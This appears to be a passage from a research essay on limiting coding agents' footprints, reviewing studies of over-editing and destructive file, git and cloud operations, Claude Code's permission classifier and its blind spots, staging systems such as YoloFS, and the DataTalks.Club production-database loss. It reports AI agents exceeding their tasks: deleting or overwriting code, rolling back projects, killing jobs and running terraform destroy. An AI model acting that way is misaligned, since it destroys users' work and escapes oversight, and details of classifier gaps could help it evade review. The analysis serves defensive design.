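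Careful planning can widen a task. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a set-up in which one model questions an agent's plan and another criticises the questions. One task was to add an argument to a function that writes tables in the astronomy library Astropy. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. When reviewers were added, the questioning model asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic did not dismiss the question as out of scope. The agent then added a reading function, removed a variable that other code relied on, and failed the tests. This is only one case, but the question sounds like one a conscientious colleague would ask, and a user skimming the plan might well have approved it.

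*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for writing a footprint down before the work starts. The study tested a coding agent on 40 maintenance tasks, some of which involved renaming or adding fields, in a company's repository of more than 2,900 files. In half of the runs, the agent received a "boundary contract", which another agent had drawn up from prepared notes on how the repository's parts fit together. The contract listed which files the agent could edit, could only inspect, was expected to change, and had to leave alone.

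Edits to files outside the expected set fell from 56 to 22 with the contract. The published scores imply that the tasks called for 108 edits, of which the agent made 46 without the contract and 74 with it. The contract therefore reduced both extra and missed edits, which a purely restrictive rule could not have done. Fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18 out of 40. Some of the improvement must come from telling the agent where to look, but in the 21 tasks where both versions of the agent edited at least one file in common, extra edits still fell from 29 to 9.

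This was a pilot in a single repository. Eun and colleagues ran each task once per condition and reviewed the patches rather than running the repository's tests. Some runs with a contract failed because the boundary was too narrow. They leave open whether an agent that finds a gap in the contract should obey it, ask for an extension, or extend it and record why. For existing files, asking seems natural, because an agent that can extend its own footprint is again following the rule "unless the task needs it".

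A drafted plan looks like the best of the four for a task of this size, provided the agent builds it from both dependencies and text searches. It requires some attention from the user. Zhang and colleagues' method of asking only about features that could alter the best plan suggests where to direct that attention. For example, the agent could ask about the subscription field but not about the nine files that plainly use the renamed field.

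### Edits that look harmless

Agents also go beyond a task's footprint in small ways that few people would think to forbid, such as unrequested refactoring. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or splitting a long function in two. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unrequested refactoring in agents' work. They took 128 bug reports and feature requests from Java projects, checked that none was mainly a request for refactoring, and ran a detection tool on 3,691 patches agents wrote in response.

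The paper opens with a GitHub case from outside its sample, in which somebody asked for the removal of three lines of dead code and the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. But overall, agents refactored less often than human developers, in 21.4% of their patches compared with 36.7%. In about one patch in ten, the agent refactored where the human had not, and some teams presumably welcome a little extra refactoring.

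Still, many of the agents' refactorings seem not to have been worth the risk. Tian and colleagues asked two language models to judge whether each one was necessary for the task and safe. One model judged 46% of them unnecessary and the other 58%. The models also judged most of the unnecessary ones unsafe, meaning that they introduced problems such as type errors or broken calls to other code. Patches with refactorings had 58% lower odds of compiling, after adjusting for task difficulty, patch size and several other factors, but were no less likely to resolve the issue. The association does not prove that refactoring caused the compilation failures, but one of the paper's examples shows how it can. An agent had to add a second version of a method, with an extra argument. It added the argument to the existing method instead, and the program stopped compiling because other code required the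 original form.

The researchers also excluded two patches as abnormal. In each, the agent had rolled the whole project back to an earlier version, which altered 476 files in one case and 111 in the other. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of refactoring, but they may be the most important patches in the collection for anyone writing a rule about footprints.

All of these agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests to see whether the patch still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded by this measure, compared with about 14% for human developers. Agents did worse than humans, however, under a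 stricter check that also took account of behaviour the tests missed.

An unneeded block can still be wanted. The changelog line in the invoice example would count as unneeded, and so would most new tests, which is why Goel and colleagues counted code separately. But 89% of the unneeded code blocks they probed changed how the program behaved, for instance by raising an error on inputs that had previously worked. The agents wrote 83% of these edits while working on the fix itself, so a clean-up step that removes debugging leftovers would miss most of them. When the researchers asked agents to audit their own patches, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

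Most of these edits probably fall inside files the task had to change anyway, so a footprint defined by whole files would not catch them. A footprint defined by functions or lines would catch more, but it is harder to specify in advance and would require the agent to stop and ask more often.

### What the proof checker is given

A proof checker verifies, before a program starts, that every possible run stays within F, which a programmer has already written in the clause. If the clause allows too much, the checker will approve a program that changes things it should have left alone. The formula W ⊆ F ∪ N is just as reliable for agents once somebody has supplied F, because a tool could check each write and block any outside F ∪ N. But an agent usually has to infer F from a sentence or two, and checking its writes against that guess can't reveal that the guess was wrong.

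Even a correct F would specify only what the agent may change, not how. An agent with invoice.py in its footprint could delete the file and still satisfy the formula.

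## Choosing which operations the rule covers

The word "modify" covers both adding a line to a changelog and erasing a database, so permission has to specify both an operation and its object, such as "edit invoice.py" or "delete the branch old-login". The formula W ⊆ F ∪ N still works if its sets contain pairs like these. But users would then have even more to list, so a practical rule restricts only operations whose mistakes are hard to repair.

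### What each operation can destroy

| Operation | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | Add a line to the changelog | Remove the line |
| Edit | Correct one line of a function | Restore the old line from the last commit |
| Overwrite | Replace a whole configuration file | Restore the last commit, if it includes the file |
| Revert | Return every file to its last committed version | Nothing brings back the uncommitted edits |
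| Delete | Remove a file, a branch or a database table | Find a commit, a backup or data the server still holds |
| Stop | Kill the job that sends this month's invoices | Run it again, after working out who already has an invoice |
| Publish | Push a commit or email a customer | Often impossible, because other people may have copies |

The risk depends on the file as much as on the operation. Suppose the invoice folder contains invoice.py, which the team has committed, and rates.csv, a table of exchange rates that somebody corrected by hand and that Git ignores. If the agent ruins or even deletes invoice.py, `git restore invoice.py` brings back the committed version. Git never stored rates.csv, so it can't restore that file, and the usual delete command, `rm`, doesn't move files to a trash folder. Deleting the tracked file is therefore safer than overwriting the untracked one, even though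 deleting sounds worse.

Reverting is riskier than it sounds. `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to a committed version and discards every edit made since, whoever made it. `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files. An agent that wants to start over after making mistakes may well run both.

A rule that applies only to deletion would miss a lot of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Unwanted writes made up 44% of the 207, deletions 39%, and leaks of secrets 17%. The writes included replacing source files with placeholder stubs and emptying files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took considerable effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups. People seldom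 report mistakes they quickly undid, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

Harm also depends on how far an operation reaches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a ten-point scale for grading harm in agents' sessions, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Killing a process can waste days of work even if it deletes no files. The article reports that during a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Claude Code blocked the commands.

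### Claude Code's defaults

Claude Code's default rules treat these operations very differently. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, interactive sessions normally start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit files in the working directory without review, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

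Anthropic exempts edits within the project from the classifier because people can review them through version control, and because routine coding would otherwise have to wait for it. Four of the five edits in the invoice example would therefore skip the classifier. The fifth, to the lock file, happens when the agent runs a package manager. The classifier would review that command and probably allow it, since the defaults permit installing packages that the project declares. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues attributed 65% of the damage in their reports to shell commands, which supports reviewing those more closely than edits.

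The table gives a selection of the defaults, sorted by operation.

| Operation | Claude Code allows | Claude Code blocks by default |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or overwrite | Changes to files in the working directory | Writes to a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named |
| Revert | | Git commands that it presumes would discard uncommitted changes |
| Delete | Local file operations in the working directory, within limits | Irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session |
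| Stop or tear down | Deleting the exact jobs the agent created earlier in the session | Tearing down a stateful resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name |
| Publish | Pushes to most branches of the current repository | Force pushes, production deployments, and pull requests to other repositories that the user did not name |

Only a few of these rules depend on who created something or when. The rule on tearing down stateful resources, which hold data or work in progress (a database, for example), is close to the narrowed rule because it requires that the agent created the resource or that the user named it. But it covers only deletion and teardown, and only where no more specific deletion rule applies. The rule about older files blocks their destruction only if it is irreversible. That limit dates back at least to March 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted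 the defaults on his blog. They allowed the agent to delete local files within the project, but that permission did not cover irreversibly destroying files that already existed.

The word "exact" in the rule about jobs also matters. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

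Claude Code also blocks deletions in shared temporary folders such as /tmp if the agent selects files by a pattern or by age instead of naming a specific path. Other programs may be using those files, even if they look disposable. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for harm that agents cause while completing a task, makes a similar distinction. Under its criteria, a user may ask the agent to delete generated temporary files, but deleting unrelated files in /tmp counts as unintended.

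Before a command that can discard work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code also runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether the repository contains uncommitted or untracked work. It includes untracked files even if the project's settings normally hide them. This is better than judging the command by its name, because a hard reset to the latest commit does nothing when all work is committed.

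### How a request lifts a block

Some blocks give way when the user asks for the action. Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules into four tiers:

1. Hard denials apply whatever the user says. The built-in one concerns sending sensitive data outside the organisation.
2. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as force pushes.
3. Listed exceptions override soft denials.
4. An explicit request from the user overrides any soft denials that remain.

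A request counts as explicit only if it directly and specifically describes what the agent is about to do. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force push because it names both the operation and the branch. "Clean up the repo" does not, because it could mean deleting build files, removing old branches or rewriting a messy history, and the agent would have to choose both the operation and what to apply it to.

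An approval has to name both the operation and the branch. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" leaves the block in place because it doesn't specify a branch. "Sort out the old-login branch" should also fail, because it specifies a branch but no operation. An approval normally covers a single action, so the next force push needs a new approval unless the user has given standing permission.

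Restrictions are easier to impose than to lift. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent cannot lift the restriction by concluding that the review has happened. This makes sense because a mistaken block usually leads to a question or a detour, while a mistaken deletion may be permanent. But Claude Code keeps these restrictions only in the conversation, and it may lose them when it condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

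Naming the target works as authorisation because the agent no longer has to choose it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents harmless but vague instructions for operating software systems, then inspects what changed. Across the agents and models it tested, it found cases where an agent acted on the wrong target or did more than necessary. Naming the target prevents the first mistake, and naming the operation as well helps prevent the second.

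Naming every item can be tedious for a user with forty stale branches. The agent could instead list the branches, with the date and author of each one's last commit, and ask whether to delete them all. This counts as naming only if whatever checks the deletion receives both the list and the user's answer. Claude Code's classifier requests leave out the agent's prose, so the classifier might not treat a bare "yes" as specific enough.

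A user can also name something without understanding what will happen to it. A user who says "delete old-login" may not know that a colleague pushed a day's work to the branch yesterday. Permission checks that read only a command's text have the same problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that `make clean` may remove rebuildable files in one project and the source code in another.

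### Where "inside the project is fine" fails

The project folder is a convenient boundary, and most of a coding agent's work happens there, but keeping the agent inside it gives limited protection. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, only 42% of the harm reached beyond the project. This doesn't mean the inside of a project is more dangerous than the outside, since agents spend most of their time inside.

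Teams often tell Git to ignore files that are large or sensitive, such as datasets, local databases and credentials. These can be the hardest files to replace, and Git has no copy of them. In auto mode, the classifier must approve a shell command that deletes rates.csv. Replacing the file's contents through the agent's file-editing tool also destroys the exchange rates, but under the published order of checks this counts as an ordinary edit in the working directory and skips the classifier.

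Another Claude Code setting, acceptEdits, also lets Claude delete files inside the working directory with common shell commands without asking. Anthropic suggests it for people who prefer to review changes afterwards, for example with `git diff`. But `git diff` only compares tracked files, so it would not show that the untracked rates.csv had disappeared.

**The only copy of a credential.** The file .env.old in the tidying test by Qu and colleagues was inside the project. Credentials are an awkward case because Git cannot serve as their backup. Programmers keep them out of Git so that people with access to the repository cannot read them.

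A line in a deployment configuration file can expose a database to the internet or start expensive servers. Restoring the old line with Git does not retrieve data that strangers have already downloaded. The damage occurs when another program reads the file, which may be seconds or weeks after the edit.

Claude Code deals with this partly through a list of protected paths, including Git's own folder, editor settings, and scripts that run automatically when somebody commits or opens a terminal. In auto mode, the classifier reviews edits to most of these even inside the project. It also checks some changes when the agent commits or pushes them. If the agent edits a deployment file in a way that would send out a secret or expose more than before, the classifier is meant to block the commit or the push. This is early enough if the outside system reads its configuration from the repository, but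 a nightly job that reads the file straight from the folder could use the change before the classifier checks it.

A better test would therefore allow an edit if the file's current contents are recoverable and no other program will act on the new contents before a person can review them. Software can check the first condition by using Git to confirm that the file is tracked and unchanged since the last commit. The second condition requires a list of sensitive files, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

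### Making more operations reversible

In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. The instruction applied the literal rule to deletion, and the agent did not follow it. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose that the file system should make an agent's changes visible and reversible. Their Linux version, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files.

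YoloFS first holds back, or stages, everything the agent writes. When the agent changes an existing file, YoloFS makes a copy and applies the change there. A map in memory records whether each affected path's contents now come from a staged copy, an original file in another location, or nowhere. If the agent deletes rates.csv, the map marks it as absent, so the agent can no longer see the file, but the original is still on the disk. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit or discard them itself.

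YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to its log of changes to the map, and it shows the agent which files the command created, modified or deleted. To go back, it replays the relevant part of the log up to the chosen marker and installs the resulting map. If the agent writes to a staged file again after a marker, YoloFS makes a new copy, so the earlier contents survive. It also keeps the abandoned part of the log, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can return to the later state if going back was a mistake.

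Staging doesn't help when an agent reads a secret, because a read cannot be undone. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to access a path the user has marked "ask", and asks whether to allow it. The user can decide for that one access or set a rule for future ones. The rule applies to the path, whichever command tries to access it.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tiny projects in which a routine command, such as a build or a code check, silently damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of those eight, a supposed code checker deleted two source files, and the agent found the deletions unusual for such a tool.

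In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent thought this was normal deployment. An agent that thinks a harmful change is part of the task won't undo it, even if it sees a complete list of the effects. YoloFS still kept the changes staged, so a user could have rejected them.

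The drawbacks of YoloFS seem modest. On 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex without YoloFS succeeded 100% of the time, also with 0.4 interruptions per task. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

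Wu and colleagues retested YoloFS with a different model on 102 tasks of the same kind and got weaker results. The agent undid changes in 66 runs, and damage remained in 35.3% of all runs, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no safeguards. The automated test apparently had nobody to reject staged changes at the end, so it left out that part of YoloFS's protection.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container without network access, records the effects, and uses a separate model to judge whether they fit the user's request. It then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Damage remained in 7.8% of the runs, and the agent completed 60.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 22.5% under YoloFS. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the command was harmless. These results may overstate how well Caper works, because Wu and colleagues also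 designed the tasks. Still, it is plausible that an agent trying to finish a job is a poor judge of the effects it has just caused.

People may review a list of staged changes better than a stream of permission requests. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Reviewing staged changes is more like reviewing a plan than answering a prompt, although a plan is usually much shorter. The tests of YoloFS don't show whether people review staged changes better, because a script answered the prompts instead of a user.

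Neither system can reverse what has left the machine. On a wider set of 682 tasks, which included leaks of credentials, harm occurred in 21.2% of runs with YoloFS and 19.7% of runs with no safeguards. The difference is only about ten tasks, but YoloFS didn't help. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. Caper prevents such leaks by cutting off network access, but an agent needs that access to deploy a program or restart a remote job.

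With staged writes, a rule could let the agent edit, overwrite and delete local files fairly freely, as long as someone reviews the result before it becomes final. Stopping jobs, publishing, and changing anything on a server would still need to be restricted in advance. YoloFS could have protected rates.csv, but not the old branches on the server.

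## Deciding what counts as created by the agent

Staging protects local files, but jobs, branches and cloud resources need a rule, set in advance, for what an agent may remove. The narrowed rule lets the agent remove what it created during the task, but it isn't always clear what counts as its creation.

The reasons for not protecting fresh state help decide unclear cases. If an agent wrote a scratch script five minutes ago, it knows what the script is for and can write it again, and nobody else has had time to depend on it. Once any of these stops being true, having made the script is a weaker reason to delete it.

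### Six hard cases

| State | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Code the same model wrote in an earlier session | Existing, unless the user hands it over |
| A subagent's output | Fresh for the agent that started the subagent, but not for other subagents |
| A file the agent has almost wholly rewritten | Existing |
| A regenerated build file | Fresh only if there was no earlier version |
| A copy | Fresh, but protected while it holds the only version of something |
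| A resource made by a script the agent ran | Fresh if the script created it, but not if the script only found it |

By default, an agent should count as its own only what it created in the current session. Suppose an agent writes a report generator on Monday, and the same model opens the repository again on Thursday. By then, the user may have corrected the generator by hand, and a colleague may have scheduled it to run every night. The model normally won't remember Monday's work, and being the same model does little to establish ownership, since a colleague's agent may run on it too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also uses the session as the boundary. In one of its example audits, the agent isn't responsible for tests that were failing before the session, but it is responsible for deciding to delete them. If a task runs over several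 days, the user can add Monday's work to the footprint by naming it.

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of the task. Its output belongs to the same task, so the main agent can treat it as fresh. Two subagents working in parallel should still leave each other's files alone. Delegation also shouldn't create new permissions. A main agent cannot make a colleague's branch fresh by telling a subagent "this branch is ours". The subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever the main agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when the main agent delegates it.

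If an agent replaces 190 of the 200 lines in invoice.py, it has written most of the file, but the file existed before the task and the rest of the program still depends on it. A rule that counted a file as created by the agent once it had written, say, 90% of the lines would let the agent gain permission to delete the file just by editing more of it. Deleting invoice.py and writing a new file with the same name shouldn't give the agent that permission either. The agent may freely remove lines it added during the task, but not the file itself.

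Build files are generated from source code, and people usually expect the next build to overwrite them. But somebody may have fixed a file by hand, or built it from source code that no longer exists. Before overwriting a build file, the agent can rebuild the unmodified source in a temporary folder and compare the results. If they match, overwriting the file loses nothing. Some builds insert the date or time, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone edited the file, but it is a reason to inspect the differences.

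Copying a file and then deleting the original counts as deleting existing state, even though the contents survive in the copy. If an agent saves rates.csv as rates.bak and then overwrites the original, the backup holds the only copy of the corrected exchange rates. The agent should keep that backup until the user has accepted the new file, even though the agent created it.

Scripts often contain instructions such as "create the database if it doesn't exist". The script may return the database's name whether or not the database already existed, so the name doesn't show that the script created it. The agent needs to check what existed before the run. For files, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed standard for recording which code AI wrote, suggests comparing snapshots from before and after the script runs. This works as long as nobody else edits the files between the snapshots.

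### When AI has written most of the code

Reading "code the agent did not write" as "code that people wrote" would leave much of a modern codebase unprotected. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI writes between 70% and 90% of the company's code, and Google has put its own share at 75%, according to TechSpot. A due-date function written last year matters just as much to customers whether a model or a person wrote it.

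If "created" means "created during this task", AI's share of the codebase doesn't matter, because nearly everything in an old repository existed before the task began. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase written entirely by AI, where asking whether AI wrote a given block of code would be pointless. It instead traces each block to the commit that introduced it and to what prompted that commit.

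### Why the agent's own belief is poor evidence

An agent can lose track of what it has made. In a long session, a summary of the earlier work might mention that the agent started a test job but leave out the job's ID. The agent would then have to search for the job by name, and several people's jobs may have similar names. In Anthropic's log, the agent that tried to cancel the wrong job had also picked it by name.

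Agents working in parallel can also mistake each other's changes for their own. In a bug report titled *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a user of the Cursor editor describes an agent running on GPT-5.2 that checked for changes at the end of almost every task. It mistook edits made by the user or another agent for its own accidents and tried to undo them, even when the agents were working on unrelated parts of the repository. Someone replying for Cursor had not seen the behaviour before and asked for details, but the discussion closed without an explanation.

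This is a single unconfirmed report, but the mistake is easy to make. `git diff` shows what has changed since the last commit, or since changes were last staged, but not who changed it. The literal rule would not have prevented the mistake, because an agent that believes it made an edit also believes it may undo it.

Showing agents who made an edit can make them more likely to overwrite it. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks that involved the same code and had some pairs work in turn. When agents could see the history of their partner's edits, they overwrote earlier work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without the history. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they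 sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

In runs with a single handover, the first agent's work met its requirement 37% of the time if the second agent had overwritten it, and 73% of the time otherwise. Recording the purpose of each edit, as well as its author, might have prevented some of this damage.

Anthropic hides the agent's own opinion from Claude Code's classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by insisting that something is "definitely agent-owned". In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier also doesn't receive the output of commands, because that output may contain malicious instructions. So if the agent tries to delete job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. The program that runs the agent could provide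 this information by keeping its own list of the jobs the agent has started.

### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

One of the best-known accidents of 2026 involved such a list, but it was the wrong one. Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. HashiCorp's *State* explains that Terraform keeps a state file linking each item in the description to a real resource. When it creates a resource, it adds the resource's identity to the file. The command `terraform destroy` removes everything listed in the file and, according to HashiCorp, leaves alone any resources that the project doesn't manage. By default, Terraform stores the file on the computer where it runs.

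DataTalks.Club runs online courses, and its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives his own account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the platform's Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The evening then went as follows:

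1. Grigorev was working on a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the live platform and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
2. He asked Claude to work out which resources were new, using AWS's command-line tool, and to delete only those. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him a list first.
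3. While Claude was deleting duplicates, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare resources. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file listed the live platform.
4. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

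The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the live platform. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. About 24 hours later, AWS support restored a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, which included a table with 1,943,200 rows.

In Grigorev's account, the loss came from a command that deleted whatever the state file listed, without distinguishing live resources from the duplicates Claude had made. Claude had to tell the two apart in an earlier step, and Grigorev reports no damage from that step. Claude was apparently wrong about the contents of the file, not about whether it had created a particular database. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake had "confused the automation about what was 'real'" and what was safe to delete, which makes it sound as though Claude mistook live resources for its own duplicates. Grigorev's account doesn't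 support that reading.

Claude's argument for the command applied to the live platform as well as the duplicates, because Terraform had created both. Grigorev needed to delete only what Terraform had created that evening. The same command would probably have removed only the duplicates if it had been run before the archive replaced the state file.

Grigorev's approval didn't help, because he didn't know what the operation would now delete. A separate list of the resources created that evening would have revealed the mistake. `terraform destroy` produces a plan of what it will remove, and a program could have compared that plan with the list and stopped at the first resource that wasn't on it. Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. In the interview, he argues that the best protection is to give agents no access to production, which would have worked whatever anyone believed about the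 file.

### Provenance records in older systems

Operating systems and deployment tools have long recorded who or what is responsible for a piece of state. They typically use these records to restrict only a few operations.

On Unix-like systems, every user can create files in the shared folder /tmp. A setting called the sticky bit allows only a file's owner, the folder's owner or the system's administrator to delete or rename a file there, according to NetBSD's *sticky(7)*. The file's own permissions, not the sticky bit, control who may edit its contents. Files are owned by accounts, so the system can distinguish an agent's files from the user's only if the agent has its own account.

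Debian, a version of Linux, needs to update configuration files without destroying people's changes to them. Its installer, dpkg, stores a fingerprint of each such file as the package last supplied it. (The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents, and it changes if the contents change.) During an upgrade, dpkg compares this with the installed file and with the new version. Debian's *Configuration file handling (from old Packaging Manual)* describes the possible outcomes:

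| Changed by the user? | Changed by the package? | What dpkg does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Leaves the file alone |
| Yes | No | Keeps the user's version |
| No | Yes | Installs the new version |
| Yes | Yes | Asks the user |

If dpkg has to prompt the user, it keeps the current version by default. *Bug#1118188* (Bill, 2025) reproduces the prompt, which describes the file as modified "by you or by a script". So dpkg has no record of who made the change, and it doesn't need one to avoid overwriting it.

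The same check would suit coding agents. The program that runs the agent could store a fingerprint of each file the agent creates and update it whenever the agent edits the file. If the fingerprint no longer matches when the agent is about to delete the file, something else has changed the file, and it should no longer count as fresh. This would detect a user's correction to Monday's report generator, but not that a colleague had started running it unchanged every night.

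Cloud resources are harder to label. In *Purpose of Terraform State*, HashiCorp explains that early prototypes of Terraform used tags, short labels attached to the resources, instead of a state file. This failed partly because some resources and some cloud providers do not support tags. A state file covers those resources too, but people can also use an import command to add existing resources to it, so Terraform did not necessarily create every resource it manages through the file.

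### Conflicts and force in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters, keeps a more detailed record. It describes each running program with an object that has many fields, such as the number of copies to run, and several people and programs may change the same object. Its server-side apply feature records a manager for each field. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* defines managing a field as relying on its value not to change. This definition is closer to the purpose of a protective rule than authorship is.

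Suppose a colleague has used server-side apply to set the invoice program to run three copies, and an agent wants five.

1. The agent sends a request with only the fields it wants to set, along with a name that identifies it as a manager.
2. The server compares the request with the current object. If the agent had also asked for three copies, it and the colleague would now share the field. But it has asked for five, and the colleague manages the field, so the server rejects the request and reports a conflict.
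3. The agent can drop the field from its request, which leaves three copies and gives up any claim to the field. It can change its own value to three and become a joint manager. Or it can repeat the request with force.
4. If the agent uses force, the server sets the number to five and makes the agent the field's only manager. When the colleague next applies the old settings, the server will report a conflict to the colleague.

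The agent learns from the conflict in step 2 that it may be about to undo somebody's work, even if it didn't know anyone else was involved. But this protection covers only server-side apply. An ordinary update changes the value and takes over the field even when there is such a conflict.

The record also depends on managers using different names. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, uses the name "kubectl" by default. If the agent and the colleague both use it with the default name, the server treats them as one manager and reports no conflict. Each agent session should therefore have its own name.

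Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers, the automated programs that keep a cluster in order, always force their changes to objects they own and manage, since they may be unable to resolve a conflict. Strimzi, which manages the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, first tries without force, and if there is a conflict, it logs it and then forces the change, according to a post republished by API Evangelist. A coding agent can usually ask a person, so it should need permission to force a change, and that permission should be narrow. A developer writing on the Kubernetes blog (2022) complained that kubectl either forces every conflicting field in a request or none of them, so an agent with permission to change the number of copies should send only that field.

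### What the records for code leave out

| Record | What it shows | What it fails to record |
|---|---|---|
| Git author | A name and email address for each commit | Uncommitted edits, and whether an agent was using a person's identity |
| Commit trailer | An additional author, such as Claude | Which lines the agent wrote, or anything at all if somebody turned the trailer off |
| Agent Trace | Which lines came from a person, from AI or from both | Deleted lines, and state other than files |

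Git's author field contains whatever name the computer is set up to use, and agents often work on a person's computer. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which examines agents working under human accounts at a financial technology startup, found that shared credentials hide who acted. Teams can solve this by setting up separate accounts for agents.

A commit trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". A trailer or author field that names an agent is usually right. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for commits with an agent's name in either place, and all 500 that the researchers checked by hand were agent commits. A missing trailer is much weaker evidence of who made the commit, because users can replace Claude Code's trailer with any text and turn Cursor's off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026).

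Software also cannot reliably tell afterwards whether an agent made a commit. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from a large collection of commits, about 6% of them made by agents, and trained detectors to find the agents' work. At best, only a third of the commits a detector flagged had been marked as an agent's. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, so an agent that writes short messages would be harder to spot.

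Agent Trace records authorship when the code is written. Each record lists ranges of lines in a file and can label them as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To look up a line, a tool uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the Agent Trace record for that commit and the range that contains the line. A record may include a link to the conversation that produced the code, and a fingerprint that helps tools recognise the code if it moves. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks put the proposal in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams. Git AI, a tool with similar aims, relies on supported agents to report which lines they wrote. Its makers call guessing authorship from the code an "anti-pattern".

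The proposal doesn't specify where to store the records or what should happen to them when somebody merges branches or rewrites history. The author label and the link to the conversation are both optional. A range of lines cannot describe a line that an agent deleted, and the format has no place for branches, databases or running jobs, which are the things an agent is most likely to destroy permanently.

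The narrowed rule depends on whether the agent created something during the current task, which even a complete record of AI-written lines would not show. The program that runs the agent could keep a short log of each file or resource the agent creates, with its exact path or ID, the session, and a fingerprint where possible. The program should fill in the log from the commands and their results, not from the agent's account of them, and the agent should not be able to edit the log. Anything missing from the log would count as existing state, since an unnecessary question harms the user less than a lost database.

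## Other people's changes inside the files being edited

A log of what the agent has created can protect a colleague's branch or database, but it doesn't help much when the agent and the user are both changing the same file. Suppose the user asks for the invoice fix while halfway through their own edit to invoice.py. The file is in the task's footprint, so W ⊆ F ∪ N lets the agent change any line, including the user's new lines, which Git has never stored.

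Users often edit code during agents' sessions. *SWE-Touch*, a benchmark built around such edits, includes an analysis of recorded sessions with real users. In 59.0% of those sessions, the repository contained changes attributed to the user.

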